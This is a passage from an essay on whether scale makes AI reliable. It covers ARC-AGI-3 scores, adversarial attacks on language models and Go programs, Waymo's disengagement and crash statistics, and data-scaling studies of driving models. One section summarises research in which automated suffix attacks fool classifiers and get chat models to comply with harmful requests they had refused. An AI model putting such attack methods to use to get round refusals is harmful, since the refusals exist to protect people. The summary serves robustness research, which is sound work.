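Memory accounts for the whole difference between the two columns, since the model is the same in both. With its reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra reached 96.7% on the adapted setup, 34 points above its best standard score, which it got at maximum effort (Constantin, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, 2026). OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% in OpenAI's own runs, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%*, 2026). Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems reasonable to let a model do so. But the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% is misleading, as Constantin notes, because the figures come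 from different setups.

The standard column is a fairer measure of the models themselves. OpenAI's models rose from 0.2% to 70.3% in eight months. The squared score exaggerates the later gains, since an agent that already finishes every level can go from 25% to 69% only by wasting fewer moves. Most of the improvement is still real, but none of these results separates the effect of larger models from that of better training.

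Results on the older ARC benchmarks suggest that making models larger isn't enough. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, tests whether a model can find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, five years of ever larger language models brought little progress on it, and base models that answer without working through the problem were still poor at it in March 2026. Scores rose sharply when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. This was a new method, so scale alone in the strict sense doesn't explain the gain, though such a general method is close to scaling in spirit. More computing power at the time of use also helps. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum, with the same weights.

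Some much smaller systems also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition using one graphics card and a pruned, compressed version of an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and keep files of what they have confirmed or ruled out. Frieder credits the result to many design, inference and training choices together. Before the full benchmark came out, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) presented a program that needs no training and instead maps the states it has reached and explores them systematically. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 preview levels, well ahead of agents built on the leading language models of the time. The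 competition and preview games aren't the ones behind the official scores, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but size is evidently not the only way to get good at such games.

Some of the rise may also come from training on targeted data. The foundation believes that models had trained on many ARC-like puzzles, intentionally or not, by the time they did well on its first two benchmarks. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. This is harder for ARC-AGI-3 because its games are secret and new, but any developer can generate practice games in the same format. No published evidence establishes how much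 developers have trained models this way.

These results refute the view that systems built on language models can only retrieve what they have seen. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into compact logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state of play, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. A learner that can do this represents the parts of a situation in a form it can recombine, which the memorising learners in the long-tail models could not do. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated by the finding but considers how robust the ability is to be the key unknown. He expects many problems in open-ended real-world tasks.

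There are good reasons for his caution. Each game has new rules, but the grid, the actions and the existence of a winning move never change, and losing has no consequences outside the game. A perfect score is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a set of 55 games, and a system that finishes all of them could still fail on about 5% of similar games, at the 95% confidence level. Skill at working out rules also may not extend to working out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user was asking for.

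### Inputs chosen by an opponent

An average failure rate weights each input by how often it occurs, while an opponent cares only about the inputs on which the system fails:

average-case failure = sum over all inputs x of p(x) · f(x)

worst-case failure = the largest f(x) among the inputs the opponent can use

If p(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it, the average failure rate is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all inputs. Training reduces this average. An input that practically never occurs adds almost nothing to it, so training has almost no direct effect on how the system handles that input. The system's behavior there is a side effect of what it learned from other inputs.

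With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker could add about 10^47 different ten-token strings to the end of an email. If only one in a trillion made a spam filter fail, about 10^35 would still work. The attacker can find one without guessing at random, because each attempt shows which changes bring the filter closer to a mistake.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of attacks on language models changes with scale. They used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). For each of six tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether a film review is positive, they trained the models on 20,000 examples. Automatic attacks then added a short string to each input, searching for one that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The *attack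 success rate* is the share of correct answers that the attack overturned. A seventh task measured how often attacks got chat models to comply with harmful requests they had refused before.

The spam task shows that a model's worst-case performance can be far below its average. Every Pythia model classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly. Yet attacking a single email with a millionth of the computation used in the model's original training succeeded about half the time.

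Greater size did not consistently protect models from attack. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen models did better on two tasks, but size had no benefit on spam and no clear benefit on another task. Only the refusal task showed a steady gain from size, and the chat models in that test had already gone through safety training. Howe and colleagues think this training explains the difference, because larger models learn more from it.

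They then tried *adversarial training*, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the resulting inputs. In each round they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained on a mixture of pooled and ordinary examples. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and with further rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples for a given level of robustness but more computing power overall, because each example takes more computation to process. Size helps here by making this targeted data more effective.

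Training models against one kind of attack only partly protected them against others. Training against a strong attack also protected models of all sizes against a weaker one. When the hostile string moved from the end of the text to slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it moved to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. This resembles the results for image classifiers, where training helped with changes similar to those the model had learned from, but much less with very different ones.

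Attackers' computing power grows too. Howe and colleagues calculated how much an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more computing power for adversarial training. For each model size, the amount the attacker needed grew as a power of the amount the defender used, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much would force the attacker to use only twice as much. If both sides doubled their computing power, attacks would therefore succeed more often.

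The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. If this trend continues, a large enough model with adversarial training would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This is the study's most hopeful result for scale, but it extrapolates beyond models of about 12 billion parameters and is based on simple classifiers and one kind of defence. Adding other safeguards, such as separate filters on inputs and outputs, might shift the balance further towards defenders. In image recognition, where similar research has gone on for longer, the studies that Howe and colleagues cite found that robustness improves with scale but concluded that scale alone is not a full solution.

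Go gives reason to doubt that very high average ability brings worst-case robustness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by drawing KataGo into positions where KataGo misjudged the safety of a large ring of stones, though it did not play Go well in general. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs, and strong human players could learn it and win without a computer's help.

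KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself, so its training opponent played to win but shared its blind spots. If both copies evaluate a position as safe, self-play is unlikely to test an attack on it, and more games of the same kind may not change this. A human professional sees the danger at once, which shows that the position isn't inherently hard.

Such a flaw has proved hard to repair even in Go, where the rules are fixed and a developer can generate as many positions as it likes. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the attacks that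 reliably worked were new variations on the same ring of stones, even though the defenders had known which weakness they were trying to remove.

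## What disengagement and crash records show about self-driving cars

Benchmarks and staged attacks test a system in designed conditions. Self-driving cars also have a long record of ordinary use in the open world, having driven hundreds of millions of miles among other people. That record consists of disengagements and crashes. A *disengagement* occurs when a test car's automation switches off because it has failed or a safety driver takes over. Crashes are much rarer, but companies have less room to choose what counts as one.

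### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report every year how far the cars drove and how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The reporting year runs from December to November. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the reports leave out private roads, other states, simulations and all driving under a deployment permit, which lets a company offer rides outside a test programme. The companies count the takeovers themselves and describe the circumstances.

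People usually condense the reports into miles per disengagement. Waymo's figure rose from about 5,600 in 2017 to 11,000 in 2018, according to the consultant Brad Templeton in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). Claims Journal gives the state's figures for 2019. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release in which the advocacy group used the state's data to campaign against Uber's robotaxi plans.

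| Year | Waymo | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 5,600 | | |
| 2018 | about 11,000 | about 1,700 | |
| 2019 | 13,219 | about 1,700 | |
| 2024 | | | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 60,682 | 646 |

In the 2025 reporting year, companies drove a total of more than 9 million test miles. Waymo reported 174 disengagements in 3.35 million miles, and Amazon's Zoox reported 20 in 1.21 million. Nuro, which supplies the driving software for Uber's planned robotaxi, reported 244 in 158,000 miles, about three times its rate per mile the year before (103 in 211,000). The counts are too large for chance to explain that rise, but it is unclear from them whether the software got worse or Nuro tested it in harder conditions.

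Waymo's disengagement record probably understates its progress. The distance between disengagements doubled in one year and then took seven years to grow by another 75%, which looks like diminishing returns. Yet in those seven years Waymo went from running a small service, mostly with safety drivers, to carrying passengers without drivers in several large cities.

### Why the series cannot settle the question

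Companies have wide discretion over what counts as a disengagement. Safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many takeovers don't prevent an accident. Templeton describes how Waymo replays takeovers in a simulator to find out what the car would have done alone. The replay may show that the driver was merely nervous, that another motorist was at fault, that the car would have drifted harmlessly out of its lane, or that it would have hit someone. The software also disengages itself when an internal check fails, often when nobody is in danger. A single count combines all of these, and companies differ in what they report.

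Chris Urmson, who then ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that drivers under pressure to keep the disengagement count low would hesitate to use the automation in difficult moments. Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, also dismissed the metric. All three companies had an interest in playing it down, but the state's spokesman agreed that the reports don't support broad conclusions about capability. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, found some of the companies' objections disingenuous, because the rules require a written explanation of each disengagement and the companies explained too little.

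Even if every disengagement were counted correctly, the number of miles per disengagement would depend on where the cars drive. Suppose a car needs help once every 100,000 miles on familiar streets and once every 10,000 on unfamiliar ones, and drives nine-tenths of its test miles on familiar streets. Its company reports about 53,000 miles per disengagement. A year later the car needs help half as often on both kinds of street, so the company removes the safety drivers from the familiar streets and tests only on unfamiliar ones. The reported figure falls to 20,000. Any company that moves its test cars to harder roads once they have mastered the easier ones will see a similar drop.

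Much of the best driving is therefore missing from the series. In the last three months of 2025, Waymo's cars drove about 27 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, based on the difference between its public updates for September and December. That is eight times the distance in its test report for the whole year. Total test mileage also rises and falls with company plans. It fell from over 9 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and then doubled.

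California has now abandoned the metric. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. The rules, adopted in April, take effect in stages. Under the February proposal, companies would report system failures and mileage for commercial service as well as testing, and every car that gets stuck while driving without a human. They would report hard braking only in testing, and only when a car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed at more than 5 metres per second squared, for half a second or longer, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

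The new rules fix the worst defect, since the records now include commercial driverless miles, but they may not capture errors of judgement. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that stakeholders asked for "system failures" to replace disengagements so that companies would not have to report routine deactivations. The engineering standard behind the term uses it for malfunctions that prevent the automation from driving reliably. A car may therefore not count as having failed if it misreads an unusual scene while its hardware and software run as built. The change also breaks the only long public series, so comparisons over time will have to start again.

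### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers' crashes

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which a car's automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The rule covers commercial service as well as testing. These reports are hard to compare with human crash records because people report only about half of their crashes, while companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers usually wouldn't report.

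Waymo deals with this by comparing only crashes serious enough to appear in both kinds of record. It takes human crashes from police reports and human mileage from state data for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ a lot between a dense centre and a quiet suburb. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that are never reported to the police.

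To be comparable with company reports, the human crash rate also has to count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Company reports resemble the second way of counting. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes for human drivers would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

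Over 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. Crashes with serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, but that figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's count may rise slightly, because the company leaves a case out of this category until it has the police report.

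These figures come from the company itself, though anyone can check them against public files. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, has done an independent comparison using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded duplicates and any events that happened on private property, involved manual driving or weren't really crashes, which left 736. They then read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

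Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

The estimates agree less closely for individual cities. In Phoenix, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 1.95 per million miles, while the IIHS study puts it at 1.33. The allowance for unreported crashes explains nearly all of that difference. In San Francisco the two rates are 6.71 and 1.27, and the allowance explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's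 injury-crash rate in San Francisco was about three-quarters below even the lower human rate.

Other differences favour Waymo, and neither analysis could fully correct for them. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and the researchers had no mileage data by speed limit to adjust for this. About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, so a fleet can beat the average and still make mistakes that no attentive person would make.

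There are few sound comparisons for other fleets. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in full. Cruise, which ended driverless operation in October 2023, is a partial exception. Using mileage reported to California's regulators, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise had a higher driverless crash rate than Waymo in San Francisco. The comparison covered only about 750,000 Cruise miles and a million Waymo miles, and it included very minor contacts. In 2019 the two companies had reported almost the same distance between disengagements, 12,221 miles for Cruise and 13,219 for Waymo, so those figures were of little use in predicting the difference in crash rates.

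### Whether the crash rate is falling

Whether more driving makes the cars better is easier to judge from how the crash rate changes as the fleet grows. A low rate alone doesn't show it, because a well-designed system might have been this safe from the start. Waymo publishes running totals, where recent changes show up slowly, but subtracting earlier totals from later ones gives the crash rate for the miles in between.

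| Waymo's driverless miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 127.2 million (to September 2025) | about 94 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 19% |
| Next 144.2 million (to June 2026) | about 89 | 0.62 | 3.60 | 17% |

The crash rate fell by about a sixth while total mileage more than doubled. There were so few crashes that chance alone could produce this difference, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 40% to a rise of about 12%. The human benchmark also fell, by about half as much, which suggests that the newer miles were on somewhat safer streets or that the human data changed.

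A rough scaling exponent puts this in the terms used for other systems. If crashes per mile fall as a power of total miles driven, the two rows give an exponent of about 0.12, and halving the crash rate would take about 300 times the mileage. But the 95% range runs from slightly below zero, which would mean no improvement, to about 0.3, where ten times the mileage would be enough. Mileage is also only a stand-in for training data, and Waymo changed its software throughout. Nine months of crash data therefore aren't enough to show whether the gap is still closing.

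Compared with older figures, the crash rate appears steady or slowly falling. In the IIHS data, Waymo's police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while its yearly mileage more than quadrupled. The rate fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so the drop isn't just due to a shift towards an easier city. However, the 16 crashes in 2023 are again too few to rule out chance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers. The injury figure has barely changed since, although the fleet has driven almost forty times as far. Teoh and colleagues conclude that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as it expands.

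Waymo's injury-crash rate is 84% below the human rate in Austin and 87% below it in Atlanta, the newest cities in its figures. In Phoenix, where it has driven most, the reduction is 71%. If the system could handle only streets it had practised on for years, its results should have been worse in the new cities. But Waymo chooses its cities and prepares for them, and none of the current ones has much snow, so these results are good evidence only of transfer between fairly similar American cities.

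One analysis seems to contradict this, but it underestimates how far Waymo's cars drove in Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted all of Waymo's reported crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, including minor ones, and calculated 10.2 per million miles in Austin, compared with 2.9 in Phoenix. The Austin rate uses an estimate of 7.3 million miles for those eleven months. Waymo's own updates show that its cars drove about 9.5 million miles there between the end of September and the end of March alone (Waymo's March total minus its September total). The true rate was therefore below 8 and probably well below it, not far from the rates the same analysis gives for San Francisco and Los Angeles.

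Figures that pool several companies suggest the same trend but are rougher. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that harmful events involving US self-driving cars rose by a factor of 1.9 from 2024 to 2025, while their mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. That would mean about 40% fewer events per mile. However, the mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's assumed share of the market. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, which would lower the count even if the cars drove no better. For California from 2020 to 2024, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found an average of 1.67 incidents per million miles and a downward trend that could easily be due to chance.

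Waymo's flat figures are also weak evidence that its software has stopped improving, because other people cause most of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. In the two-vehicle rear-end collisions, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car 13 times and the Waymo car ran into another vehicle twice. Understanding AI's article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* suggests that recent crashes are similar. It drew on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment.

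Careful driving can avoid some crashes caused by other people's mistakes, but not all of them, so no amount of training data can reduce the total crash rate to zero. If Waymo halved the crashes its own cars mainly caused, its total in the IIHS study would fall by only 8%. Measuring progress in the driving itself would require counting only the crashes to which the car contributed. There were 10 of those in 50 million miles, far too few to reveal a trend from year to year.

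### What the mileage can show about deaths

Deaths are rarer still, and the evidence about them is correspondingly thin. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing on each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The largest p that remains plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

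e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a car drives some distance without a disengagement, we can be 95% confident that it would average fewer than about three disengagements over that distance. Tesla's report to California for 2019 listed a single 12-mile drive around the company's headquarters, with no disengagements. At that confidence level, the drive shows only that the car needed help less often than about once every four miles.

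*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving before they put the cars on sale.

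Their benchmark needs adjusting for a comparison with Waymo. Driverless Future objects that it counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. Correcting this raises the requirement by about 9%, to about 300 million miles. But the national rate also includes freeways, which are safer per mile than other roads. In the IIHS data, which exclude freeways, human-driven vehicles were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with no fatal crashes would need only about 136 million miles to match that rate. Waymo has driven twice as far, and human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance.

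Whether Waymo's record beats the human one depends on how many fatal crashes its cars have had, and it doesn't publish that number separately. The total for serious injury or death is about three, so the number of fatal crashes should be between zero and three, barring cases that still lack a police report. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate at such small counts. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives these limits for 271.3 million miles:

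| Fatal crashes | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Below the human rate of 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | not quite |
| 3 | 2.9 | no |

With zero or one fatal crash, Waymo's record would already show that its cars are in fatal crashes less often than human drivers on comparable roads. Two or three would leave the question open. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths. Measuring the size of any reduction would take many more miles. To show an 80% reduction, similar to the one for injuries, the fleet would need to drive about 680 million miles without a fatal crash, though a fleet exactly 80% safer than human drivers would be expected to have three over that distance.

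The rule of three is useful in an open world because it doesn't require a list of possible failures. If a thousand faults each occur once in a billion miles, together they cause one failure per million miles. That rate would be clear after 271 million miles, even though most of the individual faults would never have appeared. The bound covers the combined rate of all failures, including rare ones, as long as future driving resembles past driving.

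That condition is hard to meet. The bound holds only for the roads and weather in which the cars collected their miles, so it implies nothing about snow and very little about freeways. It also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo's crash reports for June 2025 to April 2026 alone involve three hardware and software combinations. A new release may be safer than its predecessor or may contain a new fault, and strictly speaking its count of miles starts at zero. The rule also treats failures as independent, but every car in a fleet can have the same fault. An event that disrupts all of them on the same day, such as a citywide power cut, might cause many crashes even after years of low average crash rates.

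Simulation can supply some of the missing evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the one who had to react. These results are encouraging for the kinds of crash that kill people today, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a self-driving car would make.

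## What more data fixes in driving and what it leaves

Waymo's crash record can't isolate the effect of data, but controlled studies come closer. In these studies, researchers train one kind of driving model on larger and larger data sets and measure how its mistakes change. Three from 2024 and 2025 use *imitation learning*, in which a model learns to copy recorded human driving.

Researchers can test such a model in two ways. In an *open-loop test*, the model sees a recorded scene and predicts the car's path, and its error is the distance from the path the human drove. The prediction doesn't affect the next scene, which also comes from the recording. In a *closed-loop test*, usually run in a simulator, the model's decisions move the car and so affect what it meets next, as they would in real driving. Open-loop tests take fewer resources to run.

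### Prediction error keeps falling

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues, including researchers from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, tested a driving model that used seven cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They trained it on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations, the latter about 30,000 hours of driving. Its average error over a six-second path fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188, which means that ten times the data cuts the error by 35%, and halving it takes about 40 times the data.

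Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a curve that flattens. Working mainly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, they doubled their data step by step from 16 to 8,192 hours and measured how far the predicted position after three seconds was from the true one. Most of their models saw only the view from a front camera. With the largest error set to 1, the best fit for their smaller network was:

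error = 0.543 + 1.358 / H^0.396

At 8,192 hours of driving (H), the formula gives an error of 0.581, so even unlimited data would lower the error by less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. These estimates may be too low. When they fitted their formulas to the smaller data sets, the predictions were mostly optimistic. For example, a level of accuracy predicted to need 4,793 hours took 8,192.

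The size of the network caused some of this slowdown, which looks like a floor. A model with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million reached the same accuracy with only about 3,000 hours of data. A developer who increased only the data could therefore mistake a limit of the network for a limit on what more data can achieve.

The average is also a poor measure of performance on unusual manoeuvres, because the car was keeping to its lane in 91.8% of the data. With all 8,192 hours of data, the smaller network's error after three seconds was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 metres for lane changes and 1.73 metres for turns. As the data grew, error fell more slowly for lane changes than for lane keeping.

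In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues used far more data, training 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. Instead of camera images, the models receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights from other software. They then predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. Their loss fell steadily as computing power increased, but a formula with a floor on the loss again fitted the results much better than a pure power law.

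Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor comes from limited data, overlap between training examples and the basic set of inputs. More data wouldn't fix the last of these. For example, none of the inputs describes a school bus's flashing lights or stop arm, so more recordings couldn't teach the model to read those signals, though it might learn to copy other cars that stop. Giving the model this information would require changing its design.

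### When better predictions don't mean better driving

The three studies differ most in their closed-loop results.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Naumann and colleagues | Baniodeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest data set | about 30,000 hours | 8,192 hours | 447,000 hours |
| Main input | cameras and lidar | camera images | tracked road users, road lines, traffic lights |
| What grew | data | data, with two sizes of network | data, network and computing power |
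| Closed-loop result | safety gains slowed | no gain after 256 hours | failures kept falling |

Zheng and colleagues built a simulator from real scenes and scored their models on 100 of them. Scores for efficiency and route following rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. But a slowing score is weak evidence of a limit. If failures halved from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, a score out of 100 would rise by 5 points and then by only 2.5. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their open-loop and closed-loop tests didn't fully match.

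The plateau Naumann and colleagues found is harder to explain away. They tested their models on two simulated highways with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane. The average distance before the car left the road grew until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 kilometre, or 36 seconds of driving at 100 km/h. Open-loop accuracy kept improving over the same range.

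Small errors can build up in a closed loop. Suppose a model makes one wrong decision in 10,000 while the car is on a path like those in its training data. Suppose also that one mistake takes the car into a position that the recordings never show, where all its later decisions are wrong too. If e is the error rate on familiar paths and T is the number of decisions in a drive, the expected number of wrong decisions is:

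open loop: eT

closed loop: about eT^2 / 2, when eT is small

For a drive of 1,000 decisions, that means 0.1 wrong decisions in the open-loop test and about 50 in the closed-loop one. The open-loop test returns the car to the human's path each time, so it doesn't measure whether the model could have recovered. Human drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of how to get back. Researchers call this kind of distribution shift, which the model causes by its own actions, *covariate shift*.

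This build-up explains why a model can predict well but drive badly. It doesn't fully explain a plateau, because in the formula halving e halves the closed-loop errors. The average prediction error may have fallen through improvements that did little to keep the car on the road, such as better guesses of the human driver's speed. The simulated images may also have differed too much from real ones. Naumann and colleagues altered their training images to reduce that difference and tried a larger planning network, but neither change removed the plateau.

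One suggested remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers let the model drive, record the situations it gets into, label each with the correct action and train the model again. They don't have to identify the fault beforehand. But the model's own mistakes determine which examples enter the data, so the method relies on more than scale.

Baniodeh and colleagues found no such plateau. They adapted their models to follow a route and ran them through 30-second simulated scenarios, where failures fell as training compute grew. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between the two kinds of test because they compared models of different designs. That can't explain the NVIDIA plateau, which appeared within a single design. A likelier explanation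 is that the models received different inputs. Waymo's models receive five seconds of history, along with tracked objects and road lines, which look much the same in a simulator as on the road. The NVIDIA model saw only the current images and the car's own motion.

Waymo's blog post *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* concludes that more data and computing power can improve real-world performance. The evidence comes from simulation, and Baniodeh and colleagues, whose study the post describes, caution that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a power law. Their failure count also combines collisions with excessive caution, so it doesn't measure how quickly collisions alone decline.

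### Choosing which data to add

Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the mixture of data rather than the amount. They kept the total at 2 million demonstrations and added examples of two kinds of scene that their model handled badly, both involving moves between side roads and main roads. Increasing one kind from 4,972 examples to 21,836 cut the open-loop error on those scenes by a third. Increasing the other from 643 to 2,569 cut the error by about a quarter.

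These gains took very little data. About 17,000 chosen demonstrations cut the error on the first kind of scene by a third. If that error followed the study's general scaling law, the same cut would take more than eight times as much data of every kind, or about 15 million extra demonstrations. Returns still diminished within each kind of scene. Errors fell as examples of that kind were added, with exponents of roughly 0.27 and 0.20, not far from the general 0.188. Targeting takes less data because it multiplies a smaller starting number. Quadrupling 643 examples takes about 2,000 more, while quadrupling 2 million takes 6 million. However, targeting requires first knowing which kind of scene needs more examples.

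More data can help a driving model even with kinds of scene it never trained on. Zheng and colleagues removed two kinds from the training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway, and queuing to turn. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse on these than on similar scenes it had trained on. With 2 million demonstrations the difference was smaller, and the model handled the highway obstacles better than some familiar scenes. It had apparently combined what it learned from high-speed driving and from avoiding obstacles at low speed. This supports the idea that larger data sets help models recombine familiar parts, although the test was open-loop and neither kind of scene was an exception to a familiar rule.

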